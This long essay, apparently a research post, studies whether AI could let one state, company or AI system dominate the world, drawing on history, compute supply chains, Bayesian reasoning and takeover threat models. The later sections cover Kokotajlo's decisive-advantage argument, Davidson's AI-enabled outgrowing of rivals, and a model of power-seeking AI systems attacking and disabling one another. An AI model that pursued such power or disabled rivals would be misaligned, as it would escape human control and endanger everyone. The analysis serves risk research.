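Outsiders have few ways to check how AI firms use their computing power. Satellite photographs can show how much power a data centre uses, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or train a new model. OpenAI devoted a larger share of its compute to research in 2024 than in 2025, and it could shift the balance back without any change that satellites would detect. The same problem affects estimates for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs cloud companies to report who their customers are, because it can't otherwise tell how Chinese developers use rented chips.

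### What one firm or state could deny to others

The durations below are rough judgements from the evidence so far.

| Layer | Who could cut it off | From whom | How long until others could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands or the United States | Any chipmaker | Probably more than ten years |
| The most advanced logic chips and packaging | Taiwan | Everyone | Several years |
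| AI chips | The United States | China | Until at least 2030 |
| Gallium | China | Everyone else | A few years |
| Closed American models | The developer or the American government | Any user | Three to nine months |

Export controls on EUV machines have the longest record. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling the machines to China since 2019. Huawei still relies on older manufacturing processes, and Epoch AI does not expect it to make an AI chip with stacked logic, which fits in more circuits without finer printing, before 2030. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits Huawei's output. Even if the company smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

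China controls nearly all of the world's gallium supply, but other countries could end that control sooner. Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina, the source of gallium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could recover more by adding equipment to existing plants, without opening new mines. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban eleven months later. American companies kept getting AI chips during the ban, probably because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, which the ban did not cover.

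The countries with the tightest control over a layer of the AI supply chain are not the ones with the best models. Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, but it relies on American protection and Dutch machines. The United States can block sales by ASML, the Dutch company that makes those machines, because they contain American parts, but no American company can build one. To keep advanced chips from every other country, the United States would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to cooperate, and it would be vulnerable to Chinese restrictions on rare earths and gallium.

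A country that lost its supply of chips could keep using the ones it had for years, but it would quickly fall behind countries that kept adding more. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year. If a rival's compute grew at that rate, a country that started with the same amount and added none would have about 15 percent as much as the rival after two years.

Models are the easiest layer to cut off. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, people worldwide lost access almost at once. Models are also the hardest layer to keep from others, because no government can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. If the United States withdrew every closed American model, the rest of the world could turn to Chinese models, which are a few months behind. Chinese developers would probably then fall further behind, because they would have no new American models to distil.

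## Why has no one taken over the world so far?

No state or company controls the whole AI supply chain. No one has ever controlled the whole world either, and writers give several reasons: orders travelled too slowly, rivals united against the strongest, conquerors could not trust their own agents, conquest cost too much, or nuclear weapons made it suicidal. Each explanation fits some periods much better than others.

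### Distance

Until the nineteenth century, a ruler's orders usually travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. A governor two months away had to make most decisions himself, and a revolt could succeed before the capital heard of it.

Rome ruled an empire about 4,000 kilometres across for several centuries. Its emperors left daily decisions to governors, who knew an army would eventually come if they rebelled. The Mongols kept stations with fresh horses across Asia, so a relay of riders could cover 200 kilometres or more in a day.

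Slow communication seems to have limited how far away premodern rulers could govern more than how many people they could govern. Someone who replied to Daniel Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* suggested that premodern empires could hold only about 60 million people, and that only the Mongols far exceeded this, reaching about 110 million before their empire promptly split. But China had roughly 100 million people under the Song dynasty around 1100, and by 1820 the Qing dynasty ruled about 380 million, more than a third of humanity, half a century before the telegraph reached China.

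Before 1492, no ruler even knew of every inhabited continent. European voyages changed that, and the telegraph later sped up long-distance messages. By 1870 a cable linked London to Bombay, cutting the time for news to travel between them from weeks to hours. Distance can't explain why no one has taken over the world since then.

### Balancing

Waltz predicted that states would arm or ally against whichever state was strongest, and thought they had done so in every century. Modern European history fits his prediction well, since coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany.

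But scholars developed the theory from European history, so European cases alone can't show that it holds everywhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests it on other places and times. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), contains eight case studies: two on Rome and one each on Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

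They tested two claims. The first is that a system of states normally has two or more great powers. They counted a system as dominated if one state had military and political mastery over most of it, so Rome qualifies even though it never conquered Parthia, its rival to the east. The second is that states respond to a potential master by balancing against it, in part by copying its methods. States might balance and still lose, so the second claim could be true even if the first was false.

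The first claim failed badly. In the case studies, the usual outcome was "hegemony, not balance". The book also uses a larger dataset covering most of the known history of relations between states. In that dataset, balancing played a role only about half the time, according to a reader's summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008).

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. Each threatened state would rather let the others do the fighting. It's often unclear which rising power is most dangerous, and an alliance against one may help another dominate. Copying a rival's reforms can also mean taking money and privileges from powerful people at home, who resist.

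The test has a weakness, since dominating "most" of a system falls short of conquering all of it, and some of the dominated systems kept many self-governing states. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with any law that balancing always works. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a 2009 review of this book and three others, concluded that only a weak version of the theory might survive.

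Even in the modern world, balancing depends on what the strongest state threatens. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied the past five centuries and found that states often allied against the leading land power in Europe. States allied against the leading sea power much less often, and more allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mostly want markets, not their rivals' territory.

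Russia and later the United States also entered Europe's wars from outside and helped defeat powers that the older states might not have stopped on their own. A state close to conquering the whole world would face no such newcomers, because there would be nowhere for them to come from.

### Qin

The best-documented failure of balancing is in ancient China, which *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) compares with early modern Europe. Several Chinese states competed for power from 656 BCE, and for three centuries none could dominate. Five tried and failed because of hostile alliances, stronger neighbours or their own overreach. Then Qin, a western state that had been weaker than the other great powers, conquered them all by 221 BCE.

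Qin's rulers began reforming the state in 356 BCE. They replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and built an administration that reached down to individual households. They gave land to registered men, then taxed and conscripted them. Soldiers could earn land for a victory or be tortured for deserting. The reforms made it much easier for Qin to start wars.

| | 656–357 BCE | 356–221 BCE |
|---|---|---|
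| Wars involving a great power | 161 | 95 |
| Started by Qin | 11 (7%) | 51 (54%) |

Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it started in the second period. Other states formed an alliance in response only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin without doing lasting damage. Meanwhile, its six main rivals attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars.

Qin's rivals were not simply foolish, because until 288 BCE another state, Qi, was stronger than Qin. In 284 an alliance crushed Qi. This was balancing against the strongest state, as Waltz would expect, but it removed one of the few states that could have stopped Qin.

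Qin also used bribery and lies to break up its rivals' alliances. In 312 BCE its king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. Chu did so but received only six *li*. In 247, after losing to an allied army led by a general from Wei, Qin paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

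Hui argues that Europe's would-be conquerors were less ruthless and less well organised than Qin. They hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices, which brought in troops and money quickly but weakened the state. If she is right, Europe stayed divided partly because its strongest states made poor use of their strength. The Qin dynasty collapsed within 15 years of unifying China, but the Han dynasty soon reunited most of the country.

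### Delegation

A conqueror can't be everywhere, so he needs generals and governors, and they may have plans of their own. Between 235 and 284 CE, Roman armies proclaimed more than 20 emperors, most of them generals. Jean Bernadotte, one of Napoleon's marshals, became heir to the Swedish throne and fought against him in 1813. Joachim Murat, whom Napoleon had made king of Naples, changed sides the next year.

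Rulers could not rely on their relatives either. When the Mongol ruler Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought over the succession, and the western parts of the empire became independent in practice. The Mongols finished conquering southern China only in 1279, after this split, so no khan ever effectively controlled all the Mongol lands at their greatest extent.

The writer Gwern Branwen traces these failures to the difficulty of copying. He argues that companies are bad at reproducing whatever makes them efficient, so even a very efficient one does not take over the whole economy. Genghis Khan likewise could not fill his armies with copies of himself, and even a conqueror's children may be very unlike him.

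Copying talent would not be enough, though, because a second Napoleon would presumably have wanted to be emperor too. Branwen's imaginary replicas are also completely devoted to the common cause, with no concern for themselves, and his argument depends mostly on that devotion.

Good institutions can partly substitute for it. Qing emperors recruited officials through examinations, moved them between posts and generally did not let them govern their home provinces, where they might build up a following. The system was corrupt and slow, but it governed more people than Napoleon ever did. So delegation made large empires fragile without setting a fixed limit on their size. (AI systems are easy to copy exactly, so this obstacle may not last.)

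### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three cases to argue that an actor need not be a huge and well-run state to conquer much of the world, though the points above might suggest otherwise.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and faced an Aztec empire of several million people. He seized the emperor, lost the capital in an uprising, and retook it in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor, and ruled first through him and then through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque captured major ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, although some of his enemies had more cannons.

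Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains the invaders' success. They also had more experience dealing with unfamiliar societies and knew when they could break a promise. In his later talk, he describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing in allies for the next battle.

Several readers answered that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a force sent to arrest Cortés, and it killed the new Aztec emperor within months. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler before Pizarro arrived, and his death set off a civil war between his sons. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well, that the Aztecs still defended their capital with a large army, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories.

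His replies show that disease alone was not enough, but he probably underrates its importance. An epidemic that strikes both sides equally can still do more harm to the side whose government depends on one man. Afonso's case also supports less than Kokotajlo claims, because holding a port is much easier than ruling a country. Afonso's attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan to control the ocean's trade. A few decades later, large quantities of spices were again reaching Egypt through the Red Sea.

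Other readers stressed the role of local allies. Cortés's army was about 98 percent native, by Kokotajlo's own figure, and many of these allies were using the Spanish against the strongest local power. The people of Tlaxcala, for example, joined Cortés to bring down the Aztecs. This balancing worked, but the Spanish then replaced the Aztecs as the dominant power.

Kokotajlo also says that few such attempts failed, but some notable ones did. Pánfilo de Narváez, the man sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. In 1578 Moroccan forces destroyed an invading Portuguese army and killed Portugal's king.

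The three cases show that a small force can quickly take a large territory if its opponents are divided and don't understand what it wants. But each conqueror won in only one region.

### Cost and restraint

The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that as a state expands, it has to fight farther from home and police more people who resent its rule, until conquering another province would use more resources than it would bring in.

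Hui accepts that costs rise but shows that conquerors can limit them. Qin took nearby land first, then taxed its people and used it as a base for the next campaign. The Spanish kept many local rulers in place and took over existing tribute systems, so they did not have to build a government from nothing.

Scholars disagree about whether conquest is still profitable. Germany extracted enormous sums from occupied France during the Second World War. But an army that captured TSMC's chip factories today would not control the Dutch company that makes their most important machines, and it could not force engineers to do their best work. Nationalism also makes foreign rule more expensive than it was when most peasants cared little which king taxed them.

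Perhaps few people want to try. A blog post, *Why are there so few attempts at world domination?*, suggests that modern life is too comfortable to risk, and that would-be conquerors would struggle to find recruits. The point about recruits may be right, but rulers can gamble with other people's lives, as Hitler did in 1939. It's also hard to distinguish a state that chose not to take over the world from one that could not have. Britain and the United States are the best cases to examine.

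### The British Empire

After the First World War, the British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land and people. No other empire has held so much land.

The British government did not control all of its empire closely. In 1922 it asked the self-governing dominions for troops in a confrontation with Turkey, and Canada's prime minister answered that his parliament would have to decide. In India, about a thousand senior British officials depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and princes to govern. Between 1899 and 1902, Britain needed some 450,000 troops to defeat two small Boer republics in southern Africa.

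Britain also could not conquer the other great powers. It had the strongest navy for most of the nineteenth century but a small army, which suited a country that wanted trade and colonies more than land in Europe. This probably helped it avoid a hostile coalition, as Levy and Thompson's findings suggest. By the time the empire reached its greatest size, the United States had a much larger economy than Britain, and in 1922 Britain agreed to limit its battle fleet to the size of the American one.

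### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. People sometimes argue that only Harry Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, could ever have taken over the world. They say either president could have destroyed the Soviet Union with atomic bombs, then forbidden everyone else to build them and dictated terms.

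Truman had very few atomic bombs. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) says the scientists who had assembled the first ones were already returning to civilian jobs after the war. In April 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. The number was so secret that in 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the atomic energy law, complained that almost no one knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

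The secrecy misled even the people planning a war. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, describes Broiler, a 1947 plan to drop 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities and have enough left to repeat the attack. Its planners assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, but in June 1948 there were barely 50.

Delivering the bombs would also have been hard. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command, responsible for long-range bombing, had 22 aircraft that could carry them. Some targets were so far away that the crews could not have flown home. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and its target files were often out of date. When General Curtis LeMay took over the command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and later said that not one aircraft had completed the mission as planned.

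In May 1949 a military committee estimated the effect of attacking 70 Soviet cities with 28 million inhabitants, assuming all the bombs reached their targets. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues predicted that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender by itself, and they thought it would probably make most Soviet people more willing to fight. They expected fuel shortages to hamper the Soviet army later, but they did not think the attack would seriously weaken the army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe.

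The assumption that every bomb would arrive was very generous. A separate evaluation given to Truman in January 1950 found too many deficiencies for the Air Force to carry out the war plan at the time, according to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*.

The nuclear monopoly did little for American diplomacy either. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister to stop stalling or he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Their conference ended without agreement. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though it had no bomb of its own.

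So Truman could have killed millions of people but could not have dictated terms to the world. He might have won a long war, because American factories could have kept producing bombs and aircraft while Soviet industry burned. Harmon and colleagues thought using the bomb early in a war would bring very great advantages. But Soviet troops might well have occupied much of Western Europe in the meantime. Truman also wanted a smaller army and held down military spending against his defence secretary's advice.

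Eisenhower's position was much stronger. When he took office in 1953, the United States had about a thousand bombs, perhaps ten times as many as the Soviet Union. A naval officer who attended a Strategic Air Command briefing in 1954 came away thinking that an attack would leave the Soviet Union a smoking, radiating ruin within two hours.

The Soviet Union could have struck back by then. Documents in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954* show American officials estimating how much direct damage it could do to the United States up to the middle of 1955. Eisenhower also asked his officers what anyone would do with a victory that left the land from central Europe to the Pacific ruined and starving. His government formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

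Eisenhower therefore had a more realistic opportunity. If he had destroyed the Soviet Union, frightened governments elsewhere might have accepted a ban on nuclear weapons. But to enforce it, the United States would have had to inspect every country for decades, including Britain, an ally that had tested its own bomb in 1952. Even then, the United States would not have controlled most of what governments do. Restraint mattered in this case, but Eisenhower declined a chance to destroy one rival, and ruling the world would have been a much larger task.

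### Nuclear deterrence

Before 1945, a weak state could usually resist a strong one only by fighting its army or finding allies. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities even if its own army is defeated. To prevent this, an attacker has to find and destroy every weapon first, and if it misses a few, it may lose more than it could gain from conquering the country. This is why even a small arsenal makes North Korea so dangerous to attack.

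Nuclear deterrence protects a state's existence much better than it protects all of its territory. No country has ever tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state, but some have seized territory from one. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Neither Britain nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons, presumably because its survival was not at stake.

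Nuclear deterrence best explains why the United States could not have taken over the world in the 1990s, when it had no equal and other states did little to balance against it. But deterrence does not explain why no one took over the world before 1949, and it depends on weapons surviving a first strike. A state that could reliably find and destroy every rival's arsenal, or shoot down whatever remained, would no longer be deterred.

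### How few chances there have been

The table gives rough figures for the nearest approaches.

| | Share of world's land | Share of world's people | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongols, late 1200s | 16% | About a quarter | Already divided; unaware of the Americas |
| Qing China, 1820 | 9% | 37% | Little ability to fight far from home |
| British Empire, about 1920 | 24% | About a quarter | Other great powers; loose control of its own territory |
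| United States, 1945–49 | 6% | 6% | Few bombs and few aircraft to carry them |
| United States, early 1950s | 6% | 6% | Soviet retaliation; no means or wish to occupy the rest |

The United States probably came closest to taking over the world, though not very close, because it was the only contender that could have destroyed its strongest rival. It had this ability despite having the smallest share of land and people.

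A world takeover was hardly possible until a government could send orders around the world, so only about the last 150 years are relevant. For roughly the first half of that time, no state was far enough ahead of the others, except perhaps the United States at the very end. Since then, nuclear weapons have protected the strongest states from conquest. On a generous count, only the United States has had a real opportunity, once or twice.

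That is very little evidence about what would happen if another came along. A simple rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace, for cases where one knows nothing except the past record, estimates the chance of success on the next try as:

chance = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past tries + 2)

With no takeovers in two opportunities, the rule gives a one-in-four chance that the next opportunity will lead to one. With none in a hundred, it would give about 1 percent. The one-in-four figure is not a forecast, because it depends on the next opportunity resembling the last two and doesn't indicate how soon it might come. But thousands of years without a world ruler look much less reassuring once we consider that almost no one had a chance to become one.

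## Does the present spread of power make a single dominant actor unlikely?

Counting years instead of opportunities gives a lower figure than one in four. No one took over the world in the 80 years after 1945. Suppose every year carries the same chance of a takeover, and we know nothing else about that chance. Laplace's rule then gives the chance of at least one takeover in the coming years as:

chance = coming years ÷ (past years + coming years + 1)

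For the next ten years, that is 10 ÷ 91, or about 11 percent.

The answer is 6 percent if the count begins in 1870, when the telegraph reached Bombay from London, but 0.2 percent if it begins with the first states, about 5,000 years ago.

The rule also assumes that the next decade will be like the earlier ones. In 1940 people had lived in cities for at least 5,000 years, and no single bomb had destroyed one. The rule would have put the chance of this happening within ten years at 0.2 percent. It happened in 1945 because physicists had recently discovered nuclear fission. This is a hand-picked example, and most unprecedented disasters that people warn about don't arrive in any given decade. But anyone who knew about fission in 1940 had good reason to ignore the 5,000 years, and the same may be true of anyone who knows about AI now.

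### Bayes' rule

The fact that many states and companies share power today might still seem to count against a future takeover. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

People who believe that one actor will use AI to dominate the world by 2050 generally think a takeover would require much better AI than today's. They therefore expected many actors to share power in 2026, as did people who reject the belief, so the present spread of power is weak evidence against it. Suppose someone gives the belief a 20 percent chance. If both groups were equally sure that power would be shared in 2026, the estimate stays at 20 percent. If believers gave that outcome a 90 percent chance and doubters 99 percent, the estimate falls only to 18.5 percent.

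Evidence is more useful when the two groups predict it differently. Suppose believers think there is a 60 percent chance that the leading AI developer will be pulling away from its rivals by 2028, and doubters think the chance is 30 percent. If the developer does pull away, the estimate rises from 20 to 33 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 12.5 percent.

The present spread of power matters as a starting point. Anyone trying to dominate the world today would face several nuclear-armed states and at least two AI developers with equally good models. How much these rivals would slow a leader depends on how the leader would get ahead.

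### Grace's argument from companies

A common argument for expecting AI takeover is that AI systems will be more capable than any person, have goals that conflict with ours, and therefore end up in control. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" and finds that most of the argument still works. A large company can do far more than any individual, seeks power, and pursues profit, which can conflict with what is good for people. Companies cause problems, but they have not taken over the world, so the argument must be incomplete.

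One reply is that companies are made of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes, and who become harder to coordinate as a company grows. A developer with enough chips could run a million copies of an AI system, and the copies might cooperate much better than a million employees do. Grace anticipates such replies and answers that the original argument then has to mention these differences. She is right, because being smarter than a person is not enough to take over the world, so the case for a takeover has to rest on things like copying and coordination.

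Another reply is that she chose the wrong comparison. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that the American and Chinese governments are a better guide to what the most powerful AI systems might do, because they are much more powerful than any company. The record of governments is far less reassuring, since they have conquered continents and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy one another.

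Grace also doubts that intelligence brings much power by itself. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in the 21st century. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from what billions of other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's cleverest scientists, working on it. So an AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann would not out-invent a whole country.

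This is a good argument against a takeover by one slightly superhuman system. It's weaker against a takeover by a data centre running as many such systems as a country has scientists, which is what most of the theories below assume. Grace accepts that the outcome depends on how much total thinking AI systems do and how much of it they devote to gaining power.

### Lead times

Kokotajlo argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project could become dominant without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. People who expect power to stay divided often say that no project could make that many.

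He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he imagines the havoc that Germany's forces of 1939 would have caused in 1910. A 30-year lead would therefore have been a decisive strategic advantage, though no state ever had one. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times faster than it did in the Industrial Revolution, a much shorter lead would do:

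lead needed = 30 years ÷ speed-up

That is 3 years if change is 10 times faster, and less than four months if it is 100 times faster. DeepSeek's researchers think Chinese models trail American ones by three to six months. By this formula, a six-month lead would be enough if change were 60 times faster, and a three-month lead would be enough if it were 120 times faster.

Kokotajlo then explains how one project could stay ahead. It can use everything other projects publish as well as its own secrets, so it can have the most knowledge even if the others make more discoveries in total. Secrets leak, but slowly. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States.

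A few months later Kokotajlo found a serious mistake, which he describes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 50 ideas a year, which puts the leader two years ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rival discovers 500 a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about ten weeks ahead. The lead in time needed for dominance has shrunk to a tenth of what it was, but so has the leader's actual lead, so the leader is no closer to dominance than before.

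To stay two years ahead, the leader would have to build up 1,000 secret ideas, which it could do if it made nearly all its discoveries itself and didn't share them. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, its lead in time shrinks dramatically, because that research speeds up both sides equally, like a wind pushing both cars.

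Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thinks that a company doing about 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose forecast of the speed-up he had used, told him that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but a company would not. Kokotajlo replied that a company could first take over its own government through lobbying and "maybe some skullduggery".

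Another weakness of the 30-year figure is that nuclear weapons have changed what a technological lead can achieve. North Korea is more than 30 years behind the United States in most military technology, but its warheads still deter an attack. An actor with a technological lead would need technology that could defeat such weapons, and a general 30-year lead might not provide it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

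A lead in AI might last longer than other technological leads because AI can help develop better AI. Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that once AI systems do most of the research, the best systems will improve fastest, so even a small lead will keep growing until no one can catch up.

The best public evidence on this comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Ben Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. If that is right, the pace would have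 risen by only about a fifth without AI.

These figures are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the main finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That claim is broader than METR's finding, which mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

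In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

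A twofold speed-up in one company's AI research is far smaller than a 60-fold speed-up in technology as a whole. It could still be an early stage of a much larger speed-up, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But to pull away, a company has to speed up more than its rivals do. OpenAI has models about as good as Anthropic's, and can presumably use them for research too. If both companies double their pace and the leader stays the same number of ideas ahead, its lead in time halves.

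### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes how this could happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he stresses that his conclusions are tentative.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size doesn't change. Davidson thinks growth might behave differently after someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. Growth would keep getting faster. In his simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

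size at time t = starting size ÷ (1 − k × starting size × t)

Here k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The table starts with economies of 1.5 and 1.

| k × t | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.25 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 3.75 | 1.7 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 2.5 | 86% |

The larger economy starts 1.5 times as big as the smaller one and ends up six times as big, though both follow the same formula. The formula gives the larger economy an infinite size soon after the last row, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

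Trade changes the result because countries that trade freely grow as if they were one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market rates. If the countries producing the rest traded freely among themselves, they would be the larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 percent of world output through a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution, when Britain's share grew eightfold. The eightfold rise presumably applies to American output relative to everyone else's, since a share can't rise from 25 to 200 percent. The same calculation gives about 59 percent if it starts from America's 15 percent share at PPP. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output at market rates,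 and could try to outgrow the rest of the world together.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, for example, it would have to learn to build the ASML machines used to make AI chips. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept this setback, because it would soon recover if its economy doubled every year. The country could also reduce its dependence gradually.

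He finds copying the most serious obstacle. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had developed. If each country in the formula can use everything the other learns, both grow at a rate set by their combined size, and the ratio between them stays at 1.5 to 1 however fast they grow.

Preventing this would be hard. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but this would cost its companies a lot of money and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

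Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to exclude authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power with the help of AI might also make the effort, since it could block profitable sales without persuading anyone.

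A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would be easier to keep than this. If AI systems did all the research, no person would know the secrets, so no one could leak them or sell them to spies. The reader thinks even a small country could then outgrow the rest if it had a big enough head start and no one attacked or embargoed it. That may be right about research secrets, but buyers can still learn how a product such as a robot works by taking it apart.

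A single company would have a much harder time. Davidson supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. To overtake everyone else in nine months, before competitors caught up, the company would have to double its stock every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He estimates that just after AGI the stock would double about once a year, so overtaking the rest of the world would take nearly nine years. He has since said that faster doubling is more plausible than he first thought, because AI might improve a great deal before the company began expanding its stock.

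A lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that stayed on Earth could never overtake one that controlled most of the rest. But it's unclear whether a country with 60 percent of the world's output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources, since other countries would have strong reason to claim their share.

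### The polarity problem

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein ask whether the future will contain one superintelligent AI system or several. They call this the polarity problem. Their model has two AI systems that both want power, one of which starts later than the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the outcome to three lengths of time:

- Attack time is how long the leading system needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the other.
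- Defence time is how long the other system needs to prepare a defence against it.
- Lag is how far behind the other system starts.

The leader wins if it can attack before the other system has finished its defence:

attack time < lag + defence time

For example, if the attack takes 100 days, the defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the leader wins by one day. If both systems have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 days and the defence takes 75. The lag and defence together then take 126 days, so both systems survive.

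In the model, the leader has the advantage when the lag is long compared with the time an attack takes. In one illustration, the lag is months, an attack takes days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent. A lag of three to six months, like the one between Chinese and American models, would therefore be dangerous if AI systems could disable all their rivals in a few weeks. The number of competitors also matters, because a crowded field usually has smaller gaps between its members. The present closeness of the leading developers is therefore a reason to think a single winner is less likely.

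Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model is about AI systems and fits states less well. It assumes that the other side starts with no defence. A country with nuclear submarines finished its main defence decades ago, so the lag would matter only if the leader had an attack that could defeat the submarines. The basic version also assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two sides can't reach a bargain.

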